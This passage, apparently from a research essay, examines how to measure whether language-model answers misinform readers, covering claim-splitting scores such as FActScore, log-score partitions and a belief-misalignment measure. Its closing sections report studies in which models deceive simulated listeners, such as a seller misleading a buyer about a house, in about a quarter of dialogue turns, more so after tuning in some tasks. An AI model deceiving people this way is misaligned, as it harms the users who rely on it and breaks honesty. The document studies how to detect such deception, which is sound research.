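Refusals can also change what a reader believes. Haas and colleagues give the example of a model that could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988. Such a footballer exists, but a reader may now doubt it. The grade "not attempted" does not record this effect, nor does "incorrect" distinguish a confident mistake from a tentative one. The evaluator learns from grading which cell is true, but needs the reader's probabilities to find out whether the answer misinformed anyone.

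### A state that depends on the answer

In the mating game, a female is Terrestrial or Amphibious regardless of which signal she sends. But whether "this answer is correct" is true depends on both the answer and the world. If the Obamas met in Chicago, the sentence is true when a model writes "Chicago" and false when it writes "New York", so the sender partly determines which state is the true one.

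This makes the prior unclear, because before the model has written anything, the reader has no particular answer to assign a probability to. It also lets a model reach the favourable state by saying less. "They met in a large American city" is true, and an evaluator who checks only for false statements would have to mark it correct. (Under SimpleQA's instructions it would count as not attempted, since the reference answer is missing.)

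In the backup example, the question "Do all three claims hold?" was at least about the world, but the evaluator could only ask it after reading the answer. If two models were judged this way, each model's answer would determine the question used to judge it, so their rates of misinformation would be hard to compare.

One fix is to partition world states by which candidate answer is right. The cells are then Chicago, New York, any other plausible cities, and "somewhere else", and the true cell is Chicago whatever the model writes. Suppose a reader gives Chicago a probability of 0.4 at first and 0.1 after reading an answer that names New York. Her log score worsens from 1.32 bits to 3.32 bits, whether the answer was one word or five paragraphs long.

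To use this partition, the evaluator has to sort answers by what they mean. Farquhar and others (2024) do this to calculate what they call semantic entropy. They sample several answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, over the groups:

−Σ P(group) log₂ P(group)

Suppose ten answers all have different wording, but six name Chicago, three New York and one Boston. Their entropy is 3.32 bits if each text is counted separately and 1.30 bits if they are grouped by meaning. Grouping also gives the evaluator signals that recur. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and grouped the answers by exact text. Exact matching can work when the answer is just a name, but it would put almost every paragraph-long answer in its own group.

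Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is true, since a model that always names the same wrong city has zero entropy. The list of candidates should therefore include the reference answer and a cell for everything else, in addition to the model's own answers. In a comparison of two models, it should include the answers of both.

The main drawback of this repair is that it works only for questions with one short answer. When one long answer includes a detail that another lacks, the two don't imply each other. The evaluator then has to group them by their main point and ignore the rest.

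The other repair keeps "the answer is correct" as the state and uses the model's known success rate on such questions as the reader's prior. If the model is right 70% of the time, a reader who knows this starts at 0.7. Suppose the answer is wrong but fluent, and her confidence rises to 0.9. Her log score worsens from 1.74 bits to 3.32, so the answer misled her about its reliability. If the wrong answer had been hedged and had lowered her confidence to 0.4, her score would have improved to 0.74 bits. This method tests whether answers look as good as they are, which is close to what people worry about with RLHF.

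But it measures what the reader learns about the answer, which may be very different from what she learns about the world. A reader who correctly decides that "New York" is wrong still doesn't know where the Obamas met. And if a correct answer leaves her confidence at 0.7, the method counts it as uninformative, even though she may never have thought of Chicago before. (With only two options, as in the reading task that Wen and others used, this difference disappears, because a reader who knows that one option is wrong knows that the other is right.)

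The success rate also depends on which questions count as "such questions". GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA right, but the benchmark includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A reader who applied that rate to everyday questions would probably trust the model too little. Training can also change the rate, so an evaluator comparing a model before and after RLHF has to decide whether to update the reader's prior or hold it fixed.

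### Strict and lenient readings

An answer is correct on a strict reading only if it contains no false statement, and on a lenient reading if its main point is right. A one-word answer gets the same grade either way, but models often write more than the question asks for, and then the two grades can differ.

Haas and colleagues chose a mostly lenient reading. They tell the grader that "only the direct answer matters" and that it should ignore additional information unless this contradicts the reference answer. ("Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect.) One of their questions asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa, but added that he served until 27 May 1950. They list this answer as correct with extra information. A strict grader would have to check the later date, which does not fit the dates in the question. An error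 in the date would not matter to someone who wanted only the name, but someone compiling a list of governors might copy it.

The lenient reading also passes an answer that supports the right conclusion with invented evidence. The grade would be the same if the model had cited a nonexistent biography to support the name. This is a serious gap in a study of deception, because invented evidence can make a reader trust an answer too much, and she may rely on that evidence elsewhere.

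Under the strict reading, the invented biography counts as incorrect, but a long, useful explanation whose only error is a wrong middle initial gets the same grade as one that is wrong from beginning to end.

Strict grading also requires a verdict on every statement, and some statements are hard to check. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* reports on an August 2026 study in which the research firm Empirank checked what an OpenAI model with a search tool wrote about 182 local businesses. Empirank found evidence contradicting at least one claim about each of 20 businesses, but it could not determine whether another 479 claims were true. A strict grader can't certify an answer as entirely true if it contains an unsettled claim.

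### The effect of length

The strict grade depends heavily on how much a model writes. If an answer contains n claims and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims and an error rate of 3% per claim has a 26% chance of being graded incorrect, while one with 30 claims and an error rate of 2% has a 45% chance. The strict grade makes the longer answers look much worse even though their individual claims are more reliable. A model would need an error rate of about 1% per claim to bring the 30-claim figure down to 26%.

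Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads one question may get every claim in that answer wrong and make no errors in the next. Suppose each answer makes 10 claims and 3% of all claims are wrong. If the errors all fall in answers that are wrong throughout, 3% of answers contain an error. If no answer contains more than one error, 30% do. The same error rate per claim can therefore produce very different error rates per answer, so an evaluator has to measure both.

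OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering GPT-5 and earlier models, gives both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error, along with the average number of correct claims per response. The last column below, calculated from the first and third figures, shows how many responses would contain an error of any size if errors were independent and all responses had the average length.

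| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o when judged by claims, but more of its responses contain a major error. The formula predicts this pattern when a model makes more claims per response, as o3 does, although the differences are small and severity may also contribute.

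The major-error rates are far below the figures in the last column. Wrong claims clustering in the same responses could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. By the chart's figures, gpt-5-thinking makes about 0.34 wrong claims per response. If all of them fell in the 4.8% of responses with a major error, each of those responses would contain about seven wrong claims, nearly as many as all the claims, right or wrong, in an average response. It seems more likely that many of the other responses contain minor errors. If so, an evaluator who counted any error would report a much higher rate for the same responses.

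The two definitions are easy to confuse when a developer describes a new model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, counts responses with at least one major error and describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, says that "responses with errors" were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both statements may be true, since a 30% reduction in a low rate is small in absolute terms, but the announcement does not restrict its count to major errors. The choice of definition changes the result fourfold in Empirank's audit, where 20 businesses had at least one contradicted claim but only five had an error that the firm rated as highly severe.

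OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Longer answers could produce this gap, but part of it could arise even if answer length stayed the same. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, and independent errors become a third less common, falling from 5% of claims to 3.35%. The share of answers with an error then falls from 64% to 49%, a reduction of only 23%, because removing one error from an answer with several still leaves it with an error.

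OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses conversations that users had flagged, and counts a response as wrong if it contains any error. By this count, Astra does substantially better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not report an error rate per claim, so Astra could have improved by making fewer claims. The card's health results make this less likely, since the two models' answers to questions from clinicians had almost the same average length (3,185 characters for Astra and 3,228 for Sol). But those prompts are different, and length in characters is only a rough guide to the number of claims.

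Length has the opposite effect on the health scores. A grader awards points for each item on a list that an answer covers, so longer answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI corrects for this on the clinicians' questions by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. If RLHF made a model's answers longer, the uncorrected health score could rise while the strict grade fell, even if the model's individual claims were as reliable as before.

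## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring each one

Claim-by-claim scoring gives partial credit to answers that a strict whole-answer grade would simply mark incorrect. The evaluator checks each statement separately and reports the share that are right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a measure of this kind that many later methods build on. They split an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and define its score as

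f = (number of claims the source supports) / (number of claims)

The source is a body of text that users would trust. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia and applied the measure to biographies.

### The procedure on one paragraph

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a language model replies:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She and her husband discovered polonium and radium. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Her daughter Irène and son-in-law Frédéric also won a Nobel Prize. She died of tuberculosis in Paris in 1944. Her life is an inspiration to us all.

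Only the sentence about her death is false. (She died in 1934, of aplastic anaemia, at a sanatorium in the French Alps.) An evaluator could score the answer in five steps:

1. Extract the claims. With one claim per sentence, there are six.
2. Make each claim understandable alone, for instance by changing "She died" to "Marie Curie died".
3. Drop what nobody can check, which removes the claim about inspiration.
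4. Verify the other five. Four are true and one is false.
5. Combine the verdicts. Four out of five gives a score of 80%.

Extracting claims can hide a mistake in the answer. If an answer gives the wrong birth date and the extractor writes down the right one, the checker will find no error, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*. Huang therefore grades lists of claims on whether they cover the whole text, stay faithful to it and avoid overlap. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, in which the extractor copies claims word for word.

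Recent extractors seem to misstate answers rarely. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, of which one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports a similar check of veterinary answers that found problems in 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average.

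Context is harder to get right, because a claim can look complete without it. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) discuss a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, where the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might produce "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the verdict on each extracted claim with the verdict on a version that included as much context as possible. When the evidence came from Google, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extraction method.

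Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. "The disk was full, so the backup failed" is false if the network caused the failure, even though the disk was full and the backup did fail. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes an extraction step that restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the fact they qualify.

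### Deciding what to drop

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references, discards claims irrelevant to the question, and searches the web for evidence about the rest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an objection from the developers of VeriScore, a rival method, that the relevance check also discards many claims a checker could have verified. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims.

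Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, removes unverifiable material from each sentence and then looks for ambiguous wording. If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even when part of it is clear. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. They ran all four methods on the same set of Microsoft Copilot answers.

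| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore missed almost half of the checkable details, while SAFE and DnD kept most of the uncheckable ones. Claimify best balanced keeping checkable details with leaving out uncheckable ones, but Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests, and they used only one dataset.

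The evaluator also has to decide whether discarded claims still count towards the total. In Min and colleagues' first study, human annotators labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, and the irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Without the irrelevant claims, the scores would be about 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI's score rises more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about.

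### Checking the claims and combining the verdicts

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. For another seven, they inferred the error from the page as a whole, often because it omitted something it would have mentioned if true. Three were annotation mistakes. A percentage can lump these cases together, but a signaling measure depends on which state is true, so the evaluator should separate "false" from "no evidence found".

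Checking the parts of a claim can also give the wrong verdict on the whole. If one document confirms that a minister visited Rome and another that she signed a treaty in 2019, it does not follow that she signed it in Rome. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) studied systems that divide each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, the accuracy of the small model Gemma2-9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1% when the model checked the slots separately. Accuracy recovered to 78.7% when the model also compared the evidence with the full claim.

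When Dey and Collomosse split the claims into atomic facts instead of slots, the same model reached 93.3%, so they blame the fixed slots rather than splitting itself. But with another small model, Qwen3-4B, splitting into atomic facts lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 66.5% on a dataset that requires evidence from several documents. Huang's splitter also slightly lowered the accuracy of the best checker, from 74.7% to 72.4%, under a rule that rejects a text if any of its claims lacks support. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the best size of claim depends on the checker. An evaluator should therefore test the splitter and the checker together.

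Once the verdicts are in, the simplest summary is the share of claims that the source supports. Min and colleagues calculate it only for answers in which the model does not decline, and they note that a model can score higher by declining often or stating fewer facts. SAFE comes with a measure that also rewards the number of supported claims. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

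precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. The Curie answer scores 0.80 if K is 5 and 0.12 if K is 64. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's result as 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178, so a score of this kind means little unless the evaluator also reports K. Recall here only counts facts, so it cannot show whether the answer omitted an important one.

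### How finely to split

The Curie answer's score of 80% depends on counting each sentence as one claim. An evaluator could instead split "born in Warsaw in 1867" into a place and a date, and split each of the other true claims in two as well. The false sentence contains three wrong details: tuberculosis, Paris and 1944.

| Splitting | True claims | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 4 | 1 | 80% |
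| Each true claim in two | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| The false claim in three | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 73% |

A rule to split an answer as far as possible would not make clear where to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson show this with the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. An extractor could split it into one claim for each state, but it could also go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

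Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting method matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each text in seven ways. Six methods prompted a language model, with varying instructions and examples. The seventh used a grammar-analysing program to break the text into fragments, then a language model to turn the fragments into sentences.

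The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, but the average FActScore under the six prompts ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The set-ups with the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%. Finer splitting apparently added supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions, so an evaluator scoring thousands of texts should expect smaller swings than those in the Curie example.

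The grammar-based set-up averaged 24.1%. Only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences, and it produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. GPT-4 scored highest under all six prompts but came third under this set-up, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the average under FActScore's own prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%.

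When an evaluator compares two models, the difference between their scores matters more than either score. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT ranged from 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points across the six prompts. An evaluator who finds a change of one or two points after RLHF should therefore repeat the analysis with another splitter before drawing a conclusion. Using the same splitter for both models is necessary, but the comparison can still be misleading if training has changed how the model writes. For example, a model that started adding more safe details to its sentences would gain true claims without correcting any errors.

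### Repeated claims and weights

The simplest way to exploit a percentage score is to repeat something obvious. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. It proposes keeping only claims that are informative and do not duplicate one another. This filtering makes less difference for ordinary answers. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that it changed FActScores by no more than two percent for most ways of splitting, and by almost four percent in one case. But the models had not been trained to do well on this measure, so ordinary biographies do not show the worst case.

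Min and colleagues' formula gives every claim the same weight. An evaluator can instead assign a weight wᵢ to each claim and calculate

Σ wᵢ tᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. *VetScore* does something similar for veterinary advice, where it weights claims by risk.

Weights can also make the score less sensitive to splitting. Suppose the evaluator gives each of the five Curie sentences a weight of 1 and divides that weight equally among the sentence's claims. If the false sentence is split into three false claims, each has a weight of 1/3, and the score is still 4/5. If the model had got only the year of death wrong, the sentence would earn 2/3 of its weight, and the score would rise to 93%. But the evaluator has to justify giving Curie's birth and her Nobel Prizes equal importance.

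### Measuring what the claims do to the reader

The percentage of true claims in an answer doesn't measure whether the answer misled anyone. A reader who already knows that Curie won two Nobel Prizes learns little from that claim, but it raises the score as much as any other true claim.

To get a signaling measure, the evaluator can give each claim its own two-cell partition, as in the backup example, and record the reader's credence in the true cell before and after she reads the answer. The last column below shows the improvement in her log score, in bits.

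| Claim | True cell | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw in 1867 | True | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.58 |
| Discovered polonium and radium with her husband | True | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry | True | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Daughter and son-in-law won a Nobel Prize | True | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.17 |
| Died of tuberculosis in Paris in 1944 | False | 0.99 | 0.2 | −2.31 |

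Her total falls from 5.13 bits to 2.85, so the answer informed her on balance, and the table shows where it misled her. Padding the answer with obvious claims no longer helps the model. For example, her credence that Curie was a human being is close to 1 before and after she reads the answer, so that claim would add almost nothing.

Splitting the answer into claims still matters. The answer says that Curie died of tuberculosis in Paris in 1944, and all three details are false. Before reading it, the reader gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, and treats them as independent. Afterwards, she gives a probability of 0.8 to all three being right and 0.2 to all three being wrong, so her credence in each false detail is 0.8.

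The evaluator could score these details as three separate claims or use a joint partition with eight cells, one for each combination of truth values. The true cell is "none of the three", and the reader's credence in it falls from 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 to 0.2. The table shows her total for the whole paragraph, assuming her credences about the other sentences are independent of those about these three details.

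| How the evaluator scores Curie's death | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 5.13 | 2.85 |
| Three separate claims | 6.59 | 7.50 |
| Three details in a joint partition | 6.59 | 2.85 |

If the evaluator scores three separate claims, the same paragraph changes from informative to misleading, because the evaluator counts three times the one mistake the reader made, which was trusting a bad sentence.

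If A and B are the true cells for two claims, the joint log score is the score for A plus the score for B given A, as with any finer partition. Adding separate scores replaces P(B given A) with P(B), and these are equal only if the reader treats A and B as independent. With three or more claims, the separate and joint totals can match by coincidence for one combination of truth values, but they match for every combination only if the reader treats all the claims as mutually independent.

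A repeated claim is the extreme case. If B only restates A, then P(B given A) is 1, so the repetition adds nothing to the joint score, but scoring the claims separately counts the same claim twice. The user in the backup example lost 2.32 bits from the false claim, and separate scoring would make that 4.64 bits if the claim appeared twice.

The joint partition has 2ⁿ cells for n claims. ChatGPT's biographies in Min and colleagues' study averaged about 35 claims, which would mean about 34 billion cells. No reader could assign a probability to each cell, but the log score requires only the probability of the true one. The evaluator can ask for the reader's credence in the first claim, tell her whether it is true, then ask about the second claim, and so on. The sum of the log scores for all n claims is the joint score. Because this questioning reveals which claims are true, the evaluator needs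 different readers for the scores before and after seeing the answer, or a language model that can start afresh each time.

The log score is the right rule for a joint partition of this size because Skyrms's rule is too strict for such fine cells. Separate partitions still help the evaluator find which claims misled the reader, as long as the evaluator does not add their scores as though they were independent.

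### Miller's objection to counting true claims

Even a list of claims without duplicates can depend on how the evaluator words them. The philosopher David Miller raised this problem in the 1970s, in a debate about truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Counting a theory's errors seems a natural way to measure how close it is.

If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the answer "not hot, rainy, windy" has one error, while "not hot, not rainy, not windy" has three. The weather can also be described with three other statements: "hot", "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy". An "if and only if" statement is true when its two parts are both true or both false, so all three statements are true of this weather.

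Someone who believes "not hot, rainy, windy" is wrong about all three claims, because both "if and only if" statements are false if it is rainy and windy but not hot. Someone who believes "not hot, not rainy, not windy" is wrong only about "hot", because both sides of each "if and only if" statement are then false, which makes the statement true.

| Belief | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors in the restated version |
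|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | 1 |

The restated version seems more complicated only because we started with the original vocabulary. Someone who started with the restated vocabulary would have to define "rainy" as "hot if and only if (hot if and only if rainy)", treating the part in brackets as a simple term. Each vocabulary can express everything the other can, so logic alone does not favour either.

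Ordinary answers can have the same problem. Suppose workers built a bridge between 2010 and 2015. One model answers 2011 to 2015 and another answers 2011 to 2016. If the claims are the start and end dates, the first model makes one error and the second makes two. If the claims are the start date and the duration, the first model makes two errors and the second makes only one, because its dates correctly imply five years. Both lists are reasonable, and an extractor might produce either, depending on how a model phrased its answer.

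Graham Oddie, who has defended measures of truthlikeness, gives a realist reply that some properties are more basic than others, and that closeness to the truth should depend on the more basic ones. Being hot is a real feature of the weather in a way that "hot if and only if rainy" is not, even if the terms of each vocabulary can be defined in the other. This gives an evaluator a good reason to reject contrived claims. It helps less with the bridge, since an end date is no more basic than a duration.

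Ilkka Niiniluoto accepts that truthlikeness is relative to a problem and to the concepts that suit the inquirer's interests. On this view, Miller's argument shows that the measure needs the problem and concepts as a further input. Some philosophers wanted more, because they meant a theory of truthlikeness to compare scientific theories objectively. A relative measure seems enough for an evaluator, because a model's answer responds to a question that someone had a reason to ask. If the user wanted to know how long the bridge took to build, the list should include the duration but perhaps not the end date.

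The joint log score avoids part of the problem. Both weather vocabularies divide the possibilities into the same eight cells, so the true cell has the same probability in either. Suppose one reader gives each part of "not hot, rainy, windy" a credence of 0.9, another gives each part of "not hot, not rainy, not windy" the same credence, and both treat the parts as independent.

| Belief | Joint log score | Separate scores, hot/rainy/windy | Separate scores, restated version |
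|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 3.63 | 3.63 | 8.27 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 9.97 | 9.97 | 3.89 |

Changing the vocabulary reverses the ranking given by the separate totals, because credences that are independent in one version are dependent in the other. The joint score does not change, but it gives no credit for being nearly right.

An evaluator giving partial credit must therefore choose the claims and their weights together. For the bridge, listing the start, the end and the duration as three equal claims would not be neutral, because any two determine the third. The evaluator can list all three if the user cares about both the dates and the duration, but the weights should reflect how much each kind of error matters to that user.

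## Fixing the facts at issue before reading the answer

An evaluator who lists the claims after reading an answer won't list what it leaves out, so omissions can't lower the score. Each answer also produces its own list, so two models are judged on different states.

The second version of the backup example shows both defects. All three of its claims are true, so claim-by-claim scoring gives it 100%, even though it doesn't mention that the service needs a restart. Suppose another model's answer includes the restart but gets the default storage period wrong. Three of its four claims are true, so it scores 75%, yet only the reader of this answer ends up with a working backup.

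### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims separately can also miss a falsehood that the answer conveys. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that a Llama model wrote from Wikipedia passages. It gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure of the same name. A reader would take them for one man, yet the biography's FActScore is 100%.

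To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave the models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. To compute their corrected score, they group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, find the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and check all the claims in the group against that page alone. Three annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

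| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims must fit one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the ordinary score but lower on the corrected one. It often copied sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing the people. These are old models, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to cause confusion, so we can't infer much about ordinary biographies from the size of the drop. The reversal matters more, because it shows that the ordinary score can favor the wrong model.

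The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence. Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test cases this way from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them by a controlled amount, and the model wrote a new summary in which each event seemed to follow the one before.

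The test was whether evaluation methods score the true summaries above the shuffled ones. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.45%. The best existing method, which had GPT-4o mini compare the whole summary with the source, reached 64.23%. Newer models may do better at reading the whole text, but they would not much improve a method that discards the order before checking.

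Zheng and colleagues propose a score that multiplies the share of correct events by a measure of how well their order matches the source. With GPT-4o mini it reached 65.25%, only one point more than the same model reading the whole text. A likely weakness is that the score treats all changes of order alike. A summary with six events has 15 pairs of events, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair. The order score is then 14/15, or 0.93, even if the swap changes who started a fight.

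Both cases could be seen as faults in the claim list, since the extractor failed to write down the false claims "these dates belong to one man" and "the outing came first". But an answer with 35 claims has 595 pairs, and a reader might infer a connection between the claims in any pair. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their score does not check causal connections between claims.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 test for false content, and nine test for omission. Only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses mainly on them.

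### Turning the question into a partition

An evaluator can take the partition from the user's question. In the 1980s, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed a theory on which a question divides the possibilities into cells, one for each complete answer. "Which of Ann and Bob came to the party?" has four: both, only Ann, only Bob and neither. "Ann came" is a partial answer, because it rules out two cells and leaves two. The cells depend only on the question and the people under discussion, so they stay the same whatever the reply.

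For a language model's answer, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Write down the user's question and what she needs the answer for.
2. List the facts that together settle the question, with the possible values of each.
3. Find the true values from sources other than the answers under test.
4. Record the reader's credence in each value.
5. Give her the answer and record her credences again.
6. Score the change, both for each fact and for the true combination.

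The evaluator completes the first three steps before looking at any answer. In the backup example, the user asks why the backup keeps failing and wants it to run again. The facts at issue are the cause and whether the service needs a restart. The cause could be that old logs filled the disk, that other files filled it, or something other than a full disk. Combining the three causes with the two restart possibilities gives six complete answers, and the true one is "old logs, restart needed". The evaluator leaves out the default storage period because it doesn't help settle the question.

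Fixing the facts first also deals with many misleading combinations of sentences. If the list for Dick Hanley includes the year the swimmer died, the mixed biography makes a reader more likely to believe a false year. The evaluator doesn't have to work out which sentences misled her.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues built a measure of this kind for conversations, which they call belief misalignment. They describe the state as a vector of yes-or-no facts, written as 1 for true and 0 for false. One language model plays a speaker who knows the facts, and a second plays a listener with no reason to suspect deception. There are four tasks:

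- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The facts are whether it is big, has a garage, is in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has a backyard.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on five possible ways to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks for a donation. The five facts include high administrative costs.
- In Deal or No Deal, two players divide some books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items.

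Let φ be the true vector, b₀ the listener's beliefs at the start, and bₙ the beliefs after the speaker's n utterances. Then

misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

where ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. A positive result means that the listener ended up further from the truth. In the formal model, the listener assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with a probability close to 1. In practice, a language model reads the dialogue and guesses 0 or 1 for each fact, so the sum is just the number of facts the listener has wrong. The objection to absolute error, that it rewards bluffing, doesn't arise with such guesses, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 does not show up at all.

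In one sample conversation, the true vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and the buyer starts with (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has two errors. The seller is honest throughout, and the buyer ends with no errors. Over three updates, the misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. Deceptive regret, a rival measure, adds up the changes in belief whether or not they move towards the truth. This honest seller therefore gets a score of 2, which is high for the task.

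Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, from least to most deceptive. They then calculated how well each measure correlated with the ratings.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Utterances that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judge model's average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
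| Falsehood count | Utterances containing false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the listener's changes in belief | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Net movement away from the truth | 0.788 |

Belief misalignment performs best, but only slightly. If the 60 dialogues are independent, a 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret does nearly as well, which is odd because it doesn't depend on which state is true. Perhaps the sample contained few speakers who corrected a listener's mistakes.

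The paper's best-known result is that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being told to. This matches the average deception count over the four tasks (0.263), so it seems to be the share of utterances that the judge model labeled deceptive. Average belief misalignment for the eight models tested was 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also gives a rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF. Results for two pairs of Llama models, before and after instruction tuning, depend heavily on the task.

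| Task | 8B base | 8B instruct | 70B base | 70B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuned models often become more deceptive in the two strategic tasks, house showing and Deal or No Deal. For these Llama pairs, only the house showing results support that conclusion.

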